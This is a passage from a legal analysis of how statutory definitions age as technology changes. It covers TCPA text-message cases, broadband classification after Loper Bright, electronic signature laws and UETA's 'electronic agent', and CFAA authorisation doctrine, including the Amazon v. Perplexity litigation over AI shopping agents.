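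A definition based on effect still excludes some cases, depending on which effect it uses. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, decided in January 2026, a text message delivered a video with a recorded voice to the claimant's phone. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026) reports that the court treated the text as a call but not as one using a prerecorded voice, since the recipient had to press play. *Soliman* took "voice" to mean something audible, which excludes text alone. A company could now have a language model write a personal message to every number on a stored list without triggering either prohibition, because the message has no voice and no number generator was used.

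In September 2024 the FCC proposed a definition of "AI-generated call" in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The draft mentions predictive algorithms and large language models as examples, while the older provision named no technique.

### Broadband and the two kinds of service

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 defines "telecommunications" as sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". Offering this to the public for a fee is a "telecommunications service". An "information service" offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving" or otherwise using information via telecommunications. Providers of a telecommunications service are common carriers and must serve customers on reasonable terms and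 without unreasonable discrimination, duties that mostly don't apply to providers of an information service. The FCC has treated the two labels as mutually exclusive.

The division was easy to apply to dial-up internet because a phone company supplied the line and a separate company supplied email and web access. Broadband combined the two. A cable company carries its customers' data unchanged, which is transmission. It also runs a directory that translates web names into numerical addresses (the domain name system, or DNS), and it may keep copies of popular pages nearby so that they load faster (caching). These functions look like retrieving, storing and processing.

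The FCC classified cable broadband as an information service in 2002, and the Supreme Court upheld this in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, found the word "offering" ambiguous. He reasoned that a car dealer offers cars, but one wouldn't normally say the dealer also offers the engines. Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable companies to a pizzeria that bakes pizzas and brings them to the door, yet denies that it offers delivery. Because the text was ambiguous, the majority applied *Chevron* deference, a 1984 doctrine under which courts accepted any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute.

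The FCC's label soon caused it legal problems. Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* describes how the agency issued voluntary net neutrality guidelines in 2005 to stop providers from favouring some internet traffic over other traffic, and tried to enforce them against a provider in 2008. A court overturned that attempt in 2010. In 2014 the same court threw out the core of a binding set of rules because they imposed common-carrier duties on companies that the FCC itself had placed outside that category. The agency then changed the label repeatedly.

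| Year | FCC decision | Label for broadband | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Cable modem ruling | Information service | Upheld in *Brand X*, 2005 |
| 2015 | Open Internet Order | Telecommunications service | Upheld, 2016 |
| 2018 | Restoring Internet Freedom Order | Information service | Label upheld, 2019 |
| 2024 | Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet Order | Telecommunications service | Struck down, January 2025 |

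Until 2024, courts upheld each of the FCC's classifications of broadband, even though they contradicted each other. In 2015 the FCC described DNS and caching as tools for managing the network, which the Act excludes from its definition of an information service. In 2018 it described the same tools as information processing that customers use every time they open a web page.

Politics could influence how broadband was classified because it fitted both definitions while the law allowed it only one. No administration tried to relabel the ordinary voice call as an information service, or a news website as a telecommunications service. Broadband's label changed after the presidency changed hands, but the service had changed a little too. By 2015 far fewer customers relied on their provider for email or a home page, so the case for calling broadband plain transmission had grown stronger.

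### Who may update a definition

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), a dispute over fishing regulations, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a federal statute means. They may treat an agency's view as informative, particularly if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept to it. The FCC, however, has repeatedly changed its view of how the statute applies to broadband.

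The effect on broadband came within months, when the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit struck down the 2024 order on 2 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025), the court held that the FCC must treat broadband as an information service, and it ruled equivalently on mobile broadband. The judges reasoned that a provider gives its customers the capability to retrieve information, even when companies such as Netflix store it. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* notes that the court considered whether *Brand X* bound it before interpreting the text for itself. If the ruling lasts, only Congress, not a future FCC, can make broadband a telecommunications service again.

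*McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) went further, in a case about another definition based on how equipment works. The TCPA also bans sending unsolicited advertisements to a "telephone facsimile machine", defined as equipment that turns paper into a signal for a telephone line or turns such a signal back into print on paper. In 2009 and 2010 a McKesson subsidiary faxed advertisements to both ordinary machines and online services that receive faxes electronically. A chiropractic practice sued on behalf of all the recipients. In 2019, while the lawsuit was pending, the FCC ruled at another company's request that the ban did not protect users of online services. The trial judge felt bound by that ruling and dropped those recipients from the class action, and the appeals court affirmed.

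*McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025), in the *Harvard Law Review*, analyses the decision that reversed the lower courts. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that a trial court in an enforcement case may interpret the statute independently and owes the agency only "appropriate respect". The Hobbs Act gives appeals courts exclusive power to "determine the validity" of FCC orders and sets a sixty-day limit for challenges, but Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that disagreeing with an order's interpretation is different from declaring the order invalid. He also thought it unfair to bind companies that might not have existed during those sixty days. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that a judge who thinks the agency misread the law has, in plain English, determined that its order is invalid.

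Under the majority's approach, an FCC order can remain in effect while a court applies a different meaning to the same words. In 2026, for example, the Fifth Circuit relied on both recent decisions to hold that telemarketers using recorded voices need consent but not in writing, according to a summary on JD Supra, although the FCC's rules require written consent. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit decided *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, about a provision that lets people sue over repeated "telephone calls" that breach the do-not-call rules. Foley & Lardner's *The Seventh Circuit to Issue First Appellate Decision Holding That Text Messages* (2026) reports that the court excluded texts. For decades, judges had assumed that texts counted, largely because of FCC regulations. The FCC's rules extend the do-not-call registry to texts under a neighbouring provision, but according to Skadden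 (2026), the court found that this did not inform its reading and that the agency's interpretation did not bind it anyway.

*Howard* treated texts as calls six months earlier, but it concerned a different part of the Act, so the two judgments don't directly conflict. Congress could have avoided the question by naming text messages, as it did in 2018 in the Act's rules on caller identification.

The Regulatory Review's *Lessons for Deference From the Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (2025) states that Congress can expressly make exceptions to the new approach. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute may delegate to an agency the power to define a term, or give it flexibility through words such as "reasonable". If Congress required companies to report on "training" and did neither, a federal agency could publish its view of whether retrieval or test-time training counts, but the first company to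 contest a penalty could ask a judge to disregard that view. These decisions concern federal agencies and statutes, while California's courts have their own rules for reviewing state regulations such as the CPPA's definition of training. In the EU, the Court of Justice makes the final decision on interpretation, regardless of the Commission's guidelines.

A court interpreting a statute for itself can still apply it to new circumstances. The Supreme Court wrote in *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018) that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it, but that new applications may arise as the world changes. The word "artificial" now applies to cloned voices, but "random or sequential number generator" doesn't cover a stored list, however much time passes. A definition can therefore remain useful without an agency's help if its words already describe the new case.

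### Training and use

Lawmakers who distinguish training a model from using it have also created two categories, and some techniques already have features of both. During reinforcement fine-tuning, a model answers questions much as it would for customers, and test-time training happens while the model is in use.

Whether the division would fail as broadband's did depends largely on whether the two categories exclude each other. Suppose a recruitment tool briefly updates its weights on each batch of CVs before ranking them. Under the AI Act, the CVs are input data because the system produces a ranking from them. They are also training data because the system fits its parameters to them. The two definitions don't exclude each other, so both sets of duties could apply. This is difficult in practice because the quality criteria for training data assume that the provider can examine the data beforehand,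 and these CVs have only just arrived from unknown applicants. The FCC's difficulty was different because it had to choose a single category for broadband.

The same holds for BIS's 2025 warning about exporting chips to data centres that train models. A data centre that runs a chatbot all day and updates its weights every night is still training a model. The warning covers exporters who know about the updates if they also know that the customers and purposes are of the kind described in the warning.

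If a legislature required licences for "training facilities" and exempted "inference facilities", someone would have to give the whole data centre one label. Its operator would presumably argue that the nightly updates are part of running a good chatbot, as the engine is part of the car, and a regulator would reply with an argument like Scalia's about the pizzeria. The more the licence cost, the harder each side would fight over the label. Scalia's solution was to separate the components and regulate the transmission as transmission. For the data centre, that would mean regulating the updates as training and leaving the chatbot's daytime answers alone, which is easier if the operator's records show which computation was used for each.

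## Electronic signature law: definitions by function

In 1995 Utah wrote one method of electronic signing into a statute and built a licensing system around it. In 1999 a national body of law reformers instead defined an electronic signature by what it does and left the method open. Utah adopted the second approach in 2000 without repealing the first, so both kinds of definition were in force there for six years.

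### Utah's single method

The method was the digital signature, which is a calculation rather than an image of handwriting. *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle, 1996) explains the steps. The signer's software generates a matching pair of keys, and the signer publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. To sign an order for 100 chairs, the software runs the text through a hash function, which reduces a message of any length to a short digest, and encrypts the digest with the private key. The supplier's software computes its own digest of the order it received and decrypts the signature with the public key. If the two digests match, the order came from somebody who holds the private key, and nobody has altered it. If someone changed 100 to 1,000 on the way, the digests differ.

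Matching digests don't prove who holds the key, because a forger could publish a key under another person's name. Certification authorities therefore check a person's identity and issue a digitally signed certificate that ties that person to a public key. Someone also has to keep lists of revoked certificates, since keys leak and employees change jobs.

Utah's Digital Signature Act covered this whole arrangement. It became law in March 1995, and the legislature largely rewrote it a year later. The drafters used the term "asymmetric cryptosystem", the technical name for paired keys. A bill before the Washington State Legislature at about the same time similarly defined a digital signature as "a transformation of a message using" such a system. Utah's Department of Commerce could license certification authorities, which had to use trustworthy systems, undergo annual audits and, unless they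 were banks, post a financial guaranty. Licensing was voluntary, and the Act left courts free to accept other electronic marks under ordinary law. Using a licensed authority gave a signature legal presumptions that helped it stand up in court.

Subscribers took on risks in return. Biddle objected that a consumer who failed to guard a private key could face unlimited losses, far more than a credit card holder would, while the guaranty in effect capped what a careless certification authority would pay.

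Even so, expectations were high. More than ten states began to develop similar laws, and one optimist told Government Technology that large banks would certify high-value keys while the corner body shop sold $250 ones. Utah licensed Digital Signature Trust, a subsidiary of a local bank, according to American Banker's *Utah Licenses Zions Unit for Digital ID*, but few customers followed. The Utah Legislature's *An Act Relating to Digital Signatures* (2000) made the state's own duty to act as a certification authority optional by changing "shall" to "may". In *Erasing the Digital Signature Law*, Windley (2005) welcomed a plan to repeal the 1995 Act because nobody was using it, and suggested that the state instead issue a digital signature with every driving licence.

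The repeal took effect on 1 May 2006. According to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*, it happened because public-key systems had failed to catch on in Utah and newer state and federal laws had rejected any commitment to a single technology. Because the technical term had spread into other statutes, the repeal bill, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20*, also amended twelve other sections of the state code, including rules on company filings, notaries and controlled substances.

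Utah's definition failed for a different reason from the autodialler's. The public never became willing to obtain certificates and guard keys to sign things for which a typed name would do. Public-key cryptography itself did not become obsolete, and web browsers rely on it whenever they check a site's certificate. Nobody needed to evade Utah's definition, because people who ignored the Act only went without the benefit of its presumptions, whereas telemarketers who fell outside the autodialler definition escaped a duty.

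*Possible future work on electronic commerce* (2007), by UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, lists similar laws in Argentina, India, Malaysia and elsewhere. It warns that such laws may set fixed requirements before a technology matures, or require more security than a transaction justifies. A footnote adds that public-key systems were fairly mature by then, so some of these concerns applied less.

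Law can also preserve a technology that many people would gladly abandon. *Video Killed the Radio Star* (Lior, 2025) uses the fax machine as its main example. American health and financial companies still ask customers to fax documents, although most consumers have no machine. Lior blames inertia, the cost of replacing systems, and privacy rules, which agencies and companies interpret in ways that make the familiar method seem safe. Lior accepts that newer technology isn't always better and would let governments keep old equipment for internal use. An AI statute could similarly hold back a new technique without forbidding it. If regulators accept one way of building models as properly documented, cautious companies may stay with it.

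### A signature defined by intention

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model statute for states to adopt. Its preface cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study that found more than 2,500 state laws requiring people to keep cancelled cheques, which made it hard for banks to automate. UETA deals with all such laws at once. Where a law requires a signature or a written record, an electronic one will do, and nobody may deny it legal effect solely because it is electronic.

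An electronic signature is an "electronic sound, symbol, or process" that a person attaches to, or logically associates with, a record and adopts "with the intent to sign the record". According to the Commissioners' official comments, a click on "I agree", a name typed in an email or a voice on an answering machine can qualify. A digital signature of the Utah kind also qualifies, but using a private key only to log in does not create a signature, because the key's owner does not intend to sign anything.

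Congress used nearly the same definition in the E-SIGN Act of June 2000, which applies nationally. Every state except New York, which has its own statute, has adopted UETA. BizWest (2000) reported that the president signed E-SIGN symbolically with technology from Digital Signature Trust, the company that Utah had licensed, before signing it in ink. Utah had licensed the company under a law that covered a single signing method, which is one of many that E-SIGN covers.

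Utah's current code still has the 1999 wording. It has lasted partly because it describes a person's act and intention, which stay the same when the equipment changes. The drafters also tried to keep the word "electronic" from being read too narrowly. They defined it to include technology with "similar capabilities" and commented that courts should not decide cases by asking whether a medium is technically electronic.

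A third reason is that UETA leaves the difficult questions to older law. If two people agree by email to trade widgets next Tuesday but never mention a number, UETA treats the emails as equivalent to paper, but the agreement is still unenforceable because the law of sales requires a quantity. Older law also governs forgery, authority and mistake, so the definition of a signature doesn't have to cover them.

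This flexibility makes proof uncertain, because a court has to work out from the circumstances who clicked and what they meant. UNCITRAL's 1996 model law, on which the Commissioners drew, accepts any method of identification that is as reliable as the purpose requires. The 2007 document lists thirteen factors that may bear on whether a method is reliable enough, from the value of the information to the customs of the trade. A licensed Utah certificate would have given the parties a quicker answer, but few people seem to have wanted one enough to pay for it. The principle of neutrality has lasted. UNCITRAL (2026) describes work on merging its electronic commerce texts into one, and the stocktaking behind that work restates that the law should not favour any particular technology.

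### Europe's technical tiers

The European Union combined the two approaches. Its 1999 directive defined an electronic signature as data that are attached to or logically associated with other data and "serve as a method of authentication". It defined an "advanced" signature by what it must achieve, such as identifying the signatory and revealing later changes to the data. An advanced signature with a qualified certificate, created by a secure device, had the same legal standing as a handwritten one.

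The eIDAS regulation of 2014, which replaced the directive in July 2016, kept this structure. Its basic definition refers more directly to purpose: an electronic signature is data that the signatory uses "to sign".

| Level under eIDAS | What it takes | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic signature | Data that the signatory uses to sign | Courts may not reject it solely because it is electronic or below the qualified level |
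| Advanced | Also a unique link to the signatory, identification, control by the signatory, and detection of later changes | Same protection; public services may insist on this level |
| Qualified | Also a certified device and a qualified certificate | Equal to a handwritten signature |

A 2024 revision created a European digital identity wallet, an app for storing official credentials, and required that individuals be able to make qualified signatures with it free of charge. The revision did not change the basic definition.

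The upper tiers are not really neutral. UNCITRAL observed in 2007 that laws of this type usually define secure signatures in terms of public-key systems, and Singapore's law automatically treated a digital signature with a trustworthy certificate as secure. If the technical description becomes outdated, a signer using a newer method loses only the automatic equivalence with a handwritten signature. The signature can still be valid, because the basic definition doesn't depend on that description.

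### The electronic agent

UETA also covers machines that make contracts. An "electronic agent" is "a computer program or an electronic or other automated means" that someone uses "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", in whole or in part, "without review or action by an individual". The drafters give two simple examples, an online bookshop that confirms orders by itself and a car maker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knows its terms. According to the comment on that section, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

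In the official comment to section 2, which contains the definition, the Commissioners wrote that the act treats an agent as a tool that works within its preset programming. They thought it conceivable, however, that programs would become autonomous within the act's useful life. Quoting a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison, they described computers able to "learn through experience, modify the instructions in their own programs" and devise new ones. If that happened, they wrote, "courts may construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly".

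Courts hardly need the invitation, because the definition depends on whether someone uses the program and whether a person reviews what it does, not on how the program acquired its behaviour. A shopping agent built on a language model therefore fits as easily as the car maker's computer, and would still fit if it altered itself. The assumption about preset programming appears only in the comments, which guide courts but do not bind them. If the drafters had put it in the definition, companies could now be litigating whether a trained model has any preset programming.

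The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* (2026) also calls the definition broad and technology-neutral, and concludes that AI shopping agents can probably bind the people who use them. Many of these products still ask the user to confirm a purchase, and the user then makes the contract with an ordinary click. E-SIGN has a similar clause for contracts that electronic agents make. TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word* points to its condition that the agent's action be "legally attributable" to the person it would bind. Congress allowed machines to take part in making a contract but left other law to decide whom the contract binds.

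Courts have mostly treated the software as a tool. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* discusses two cases, both from outside the United States and so not decided under UETA. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, a cryptocurrency exchange had cancelled trades that algorithms had made at about 250 times the market price. The exchange wanted the court to attribute the algorithm's supposed knowledge of the error to the trader behind it. The court looked instead at what the programmer had known and upheld the contracts, reasoning that the program was deterministic and could do only what it was programmed to do. That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model.

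Air Canada argued the opposite in 2024, after its chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount retrospectively. The airline called the chatbot "a separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, although the claim was about misleading information, not the formation of a contract.

Scholars disagree about why a machine's agreement should bind anyone. James Toomey, a law professor at the University of Iowa, imagines one language model offering 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepting. Courts often say that contracts depend on outward signs of agreement, which this exchange has. Toomey thinks enforcing it would be absurd, because nobody meant anything by the words and because the usual reasons for enforcing promises, such as respect for people's autonomy, concern persons. Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?*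 (2026), shares much of this theory but considers it irrelevant. On Hoffman's reading, section 14 legally attributes whatever the agent did to the person who deployed it. Real disputes will also involve suppliers who have shipped goods relying on the deal.

In Hoffman's example, a purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions in a weekend and, through a configuration error, accepts a clause that shifts liability to its owner. On Monday the company takes delivery and pays the invoices. Under the doctrine of ratification, someone who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act adopts the act, including its terms. UETA's definition does not help determine whether a company has "knowingly" accepted anything if it never looked.

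Nobody in this debate seems to think that AI agents fall outside the definition, but writers disagree about the law around it. Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, finds ordinary contract doctrine flexible enough. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* presents a paper by Hoffman and Bridget McCormack, who expect costly and unpredictable results when courts apply doctrines not designed for AI agents. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises Christina Lee's argument that developers influence agents in ways that the law of agency overlooks. Desai (2026) would rather look to software engineering for solutions than apply rules for human agents to programs.

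UETA's rule on errors has aged less well than its definition because the drafters wrote the rule for people dealing with a business's machine, and those people may now have agents of their own. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that overreaches and commits its user to 100 self-heating mugs of matcha. Both Stanford and the Future of Privacy Forum suggest that the user could undo such a deal if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. But the rule protects only an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with the electronic agent "of another person", such as a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a retailer's website. According to the official comment, other rules, chiefly the general law of mistake, cover the machine's own errors. A user whose own agent bought the mugs typed nothing wrong, so applying the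 rule to that user would stretch it.

### Permission and duty

UETA's definitions met little challenge partly because they had few legal consequences. The Commissioners described the act as minimalist and procedural. It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and it excludes wills and most of the Uniform Commercial Code, the states' main body of commercial law. It aimed to stop people from refusing a signature for being electronic, and a business that wants its online sales to be valid has no reason to argue that a click isn't a "process".

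Suppose instead that a state charged companies $50 for every electronic signature they collected. Online shops would argue that a customer who clicks "Buy" intends to buy, not to sign anything. The state would cite the official comment on clicking "I agree". Judges would have to examine "intent to sign" as closely as they examined the final phrase of the autodialler definition, and small firms would complain, with some reason, that the fee applied to every email with a name at the bottom. Air Canada's argument arose from similar pressure. Companies accept that software acts on their behalf when it brings in sales, but Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate entity after the chatbot made an expensive mistake.

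Legal definitions of training mostly serve to impose duties. California's privacy regulations define training with verbs about as broad as UETA's wording, and businesses objected to that breadth. An overly broad definition did little harm in UETA, because a doubtful signature could still fail under the law of fraud or mistake. But a company wrongly covered by a reporting duty has to pay for the report.

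Signatures were also easier to define by function than AI training is, because people had agreed for centuries on what signing is for. The drafters could define a signature by the signer's intention, regardless of the tool used. Training has no single purpose in law, because duties to disclose data and duties to assess risk serve different aims. A drafter who wants to define training by its function has to decide which of these aims the statute serves.

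## Computer crime law: broad words applied to new conduct

In the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, Congress defined a federal crime in words as broad as UETA's. The Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information, but it doesn't define "access" or "authorization". Congress was mainly worried about people breaking into government and bank computers. Prosecutors and companies have since used the same words against employees who ignored office rules, a firm that copied public web pages, and the maker of a browser that shops for its user.

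### From bank computers to every connected device

The first version of the law, passed in 1984, protected little more than classified information, financial records and government computers. The 1986 Act covered "federal interest" computers, meaning those used by the government or a financial institution, and crimes that involved computers in more than one state. In 1996 Congress replaced this term with "protected computer", which includes any computer used in interstate commerce or communication. Later amendments added computers abroad and computers that merely affect interstate commerce. Any device on the internet now qualifies, so the type of computer involved now hardly limits the Act's reach.

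The meaning of "computer" widened without action by Congress. The Act covers any "high speed data processing device" that performs logical, arithmetic or storage functions, with exceptions for devices such as automated typewriters and handheld calculators. By the standards of the 1980s, almost every modern chip is high speed. In *United States v. Kramer* (2011), the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit held that a basic mobile phone is a computer under this definition, even if its owner only makes calls and sends texts. The court accepted that Congress might not have foreseen this result, but left Congress to correct it. The Supreme Court took much the same position in Noah Duguid's case ten years later, although there the old wording did not cover the newer machine.

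### Authorisation by policy and contract

In 1994 Congress also allowed victims to sue, so companies could bring claims under the Act. With so many more computers and claimants, the meaning of "authorization" mattered much more. The Act says only that people exceed their authorised access when they use it to obtain or alter information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Appeals courts disagreed about whether an employer's handbook or a website's terms could determine what someone was entitled to, or whether only a password could.

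| Case | Appeals court | What the person did | Within the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006) | Seventh Circuit | Erased files on a work laptop before leaving to compete with his employer | Yes, because disloyalty ended his authorisation |
| *United States v. Rodriguez* (2010) | Eleventh Circuit | Looked up acquaintances in Social Security records for personal reasons | Yes |
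| *United States v. Nosal* (2012) | Ninth Circuit | Had former colleagues download confidential data for a rival business | No |
| *United States v. Valle* (2015) | Second Circuit | Searched a police database for a woman he knew, with no police purpose | No |

In *Nosal*, Judge Kozinski pointed out that the government's reading would make it a federal crime to lie about one's height on a dating site that required honest profiles. He added that website owners can rewrite their terms whenever they like, so lawful conduct could become a crime without any legislature acting.

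Prosecutors had already tried something similar in 2008, when they charged Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who had helped create a fake MySpace profile to deceive a 13-year-old girl, who later killed herself. Missouri prosecutors had found no state law that applied. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace had its servers, argued that Drew had accessed the servers without authorisation because the site's terms required truthful information. A jury convicted her of misdemeanours, but the judge threw out the verdict in 2009, reasoning that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague if every deliberate breach of a website's terms were a crime. Millions of people had presumably broken the same terms, and the Act's wording did not distinguish them from Drew.

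### Gates up or down

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, was allowed to search a licence plate database for police work. He ran a search for an acquaintance in return for about $5,000. The acquaintance, who was working with the FBI, had said he wanted to know whether a woman he had met at a strip club was an undercover officer. Van Buren had used his own valid password, but the Eleventh Circuit followed *Rodriguez* and upheld his conviction.

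The Supreme Court reversed it, six to three, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Much of the argument concerned the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". The government took it to mean that Van Buren was not entitled to the record for that purpose. Justice Barrett, in the majority opinion, took it to refer to the method, which was using a computer he was allowed to use. He could retrieve licence records that way, so his motive made no difference. She called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or a particular area inside it such as a file or database. She noted that on the government's reading, an employee who sent a personal email from an office computer might be committing a crime.

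Justice Thomas replied in dissent that permission to use other people's property usually depends on the purpose. For example, a valet may park a car but may not take it for a joyride. That is a fair account of ordinary property law, but applying it to computer crime would have let employers and websites decide, through their rules, what counted as a federal crime.

The majority's test is also incomplete, because the Court declined in a footnote to decide whether only a technical barrier can lower a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute people merely for embellishing a dating profile or checking sports scores at work, but a later attorney general could withdraw that policy, and it doesn't bind companies that sue.

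The Ninth Circuit applied the test to public websites in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop and invoked the CFAA. The court upheld a preliminary injunction in hiQ's favour because a page that anyone can open without a password has no gate to raise or lower. But the trial court found later that year that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

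### Amazon and the Comet browser

Neither case involved software entering a password-protected account with the customer's permission but against the website's wishes. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for its user. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would, while the Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next.

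Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute over its Comet browser. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that the complaint alleged Amazon had put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and Perplexity had, within 24 hours, released a version designed to evade it. Amazon also objected that Comet did not disclose when an agent was shopping. In a public reply quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity said that customers' login details stay on their own devices and that Amazon was more interested in showing people advertisements.

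On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The order went on hold later that month, and Perplexity appealed. At the June hearing, one appeals judge worried about the unintended consequences of applying a decades-old statute to AI, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Judge Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, and added that much of the case depended on the proper analogy, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

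The same court had used an earlier key analogy that favoured Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures, which gathered people's social media accounts in one place, kept accessing Facebook with users' permission after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address. The court compared this to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can ban that person even though the friend gave permission. The court held Power Ventures liable from the time it received the letter.

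On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit nevertheless ruled for Perplexity and vacated the order. Its central finding was that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, so the person accessing Amazon was the customer, and *Power Ventures* did not apply. The judges relied partly on a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and others, which explained that Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not count as entering Amazon's computers.

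The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an agent. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, although the California statute defines access more broadly and applies to a person who causes unauthorised access. This seems the weaker part of the ruling, since Perplexity's servers determine where the Assistant goes next, which could count as causing the access.

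The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" on the facts before it and declined to set general rules for AI agents. It noted in a footnote that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who adds comments to McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon might sue Perplexity's customers instead if they are the ones who access Amazon. He also expects courts to look closely at how much each software provider does, leading to inconsistent results and high legal costs.

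*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that on 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request for a rehearing by the full court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges about something its own servers contradicted, and now relies more on contract law than on hacking law, much as LinkedIn did. As of December 2026, that filing is the latest reported step, and neither side has won the case.

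The accusation about the servers could matter a good deal because the appeal depended on which computer did what. Those facts can easily change, as Amazon's next dispute shows. On 20 September it blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use. According to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf* (Deutscher, 2026), each copy of Muse runs in a virtual machine on Meta's infrastructure, not on the customer's own computer. Meta could still argue that Muse is a tool and that the customer is the one accessing Amazon, but Amazon could argue that Meta's machines are gaining access, as Power Ventures' machines did. Congress didn't mention equipment when it wrote "access", but how the word applies to agents may depend on where the software runs.

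### "Learns from data"

When a law doesn't define a verb, prosecutors and private contracts determine how far the law reaches until a court narrows it. For the CFAA, that took 35 years, from 1986 to *Van Buren* in 2021, and judges are still working out what "access" means. BIS's proposed cloud rule also leaves "learns" undefined.

Suppose that wording were in force, with penalties. A customer rents cloud computers to run a finished model, connects it to 10,000 technical manuals for retrieval and saves notes on every conversation. The customer's advertisements promise an assistant that "learns" from each call. An official who wanted the customer reported could cite the advertisements, while an official who did not could point out that the weights never change. The cloud provider would be liable if it guessed wrong, so it would probably write its own definition of training into its customer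 contracts. Another provider would choose different wording, and one would then report work that the other would not.

A judge who finally had to decide would be tempted to hold that a model learns if and only if its weights change, a test as simple as Barrett's gates. If violations were crimes, the rule of lenity would also favor this test. The result, reached after years of uncertainty, would be close to the AI Act's "fitting its learnable parameters" but only loosely related to the purpose of the rule. Van Buren sold a police search, which is plainly an abuse of a database, yet the narrowed CFAA does not cover it. Similarly, if the 10,000 manuals described how to attack computer networks, they might make the model more dangerous than a round of fine-tuning would, but the narrowed rule would not cover them.

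BIS's limit to large models of concern would have prevented much of this trouble. The CFAA started with a similar limit, the "federal interest" computer. Congress then widened that term without defining "access" or "authorization", so those words came to apply to almost everybody. The same could happen to an AI statute if a legislature lowered its size threshold but kept a vague verb.

### Email as people used it in 1986

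Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in the same month as the CFAA, to protect messages held by service providers. The Act defined its categories in some detail, based on how people used email at the time. Customers dialled in to a provider and downloaded any new messages, and the provider usually deleted its copies. Separately, businesses without large computers of their own sent data such as payrolls to outside companies for storage and processing.

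The Act has a category for each practice. "Electronic storage" means temporary storage incidental to a message's transmission, or storage by the provider "for purposes of backup protection". A "remote computing service" offers the public computer storage or processing. The government needed a warrant to obtain a message that had been in electronic storage for 180 days or less. For older messages, or data held by a remote computing service, it needed only a subpoena or a court order with a lower standard of proof, provided that it notified the customer. It could often delay the notice.

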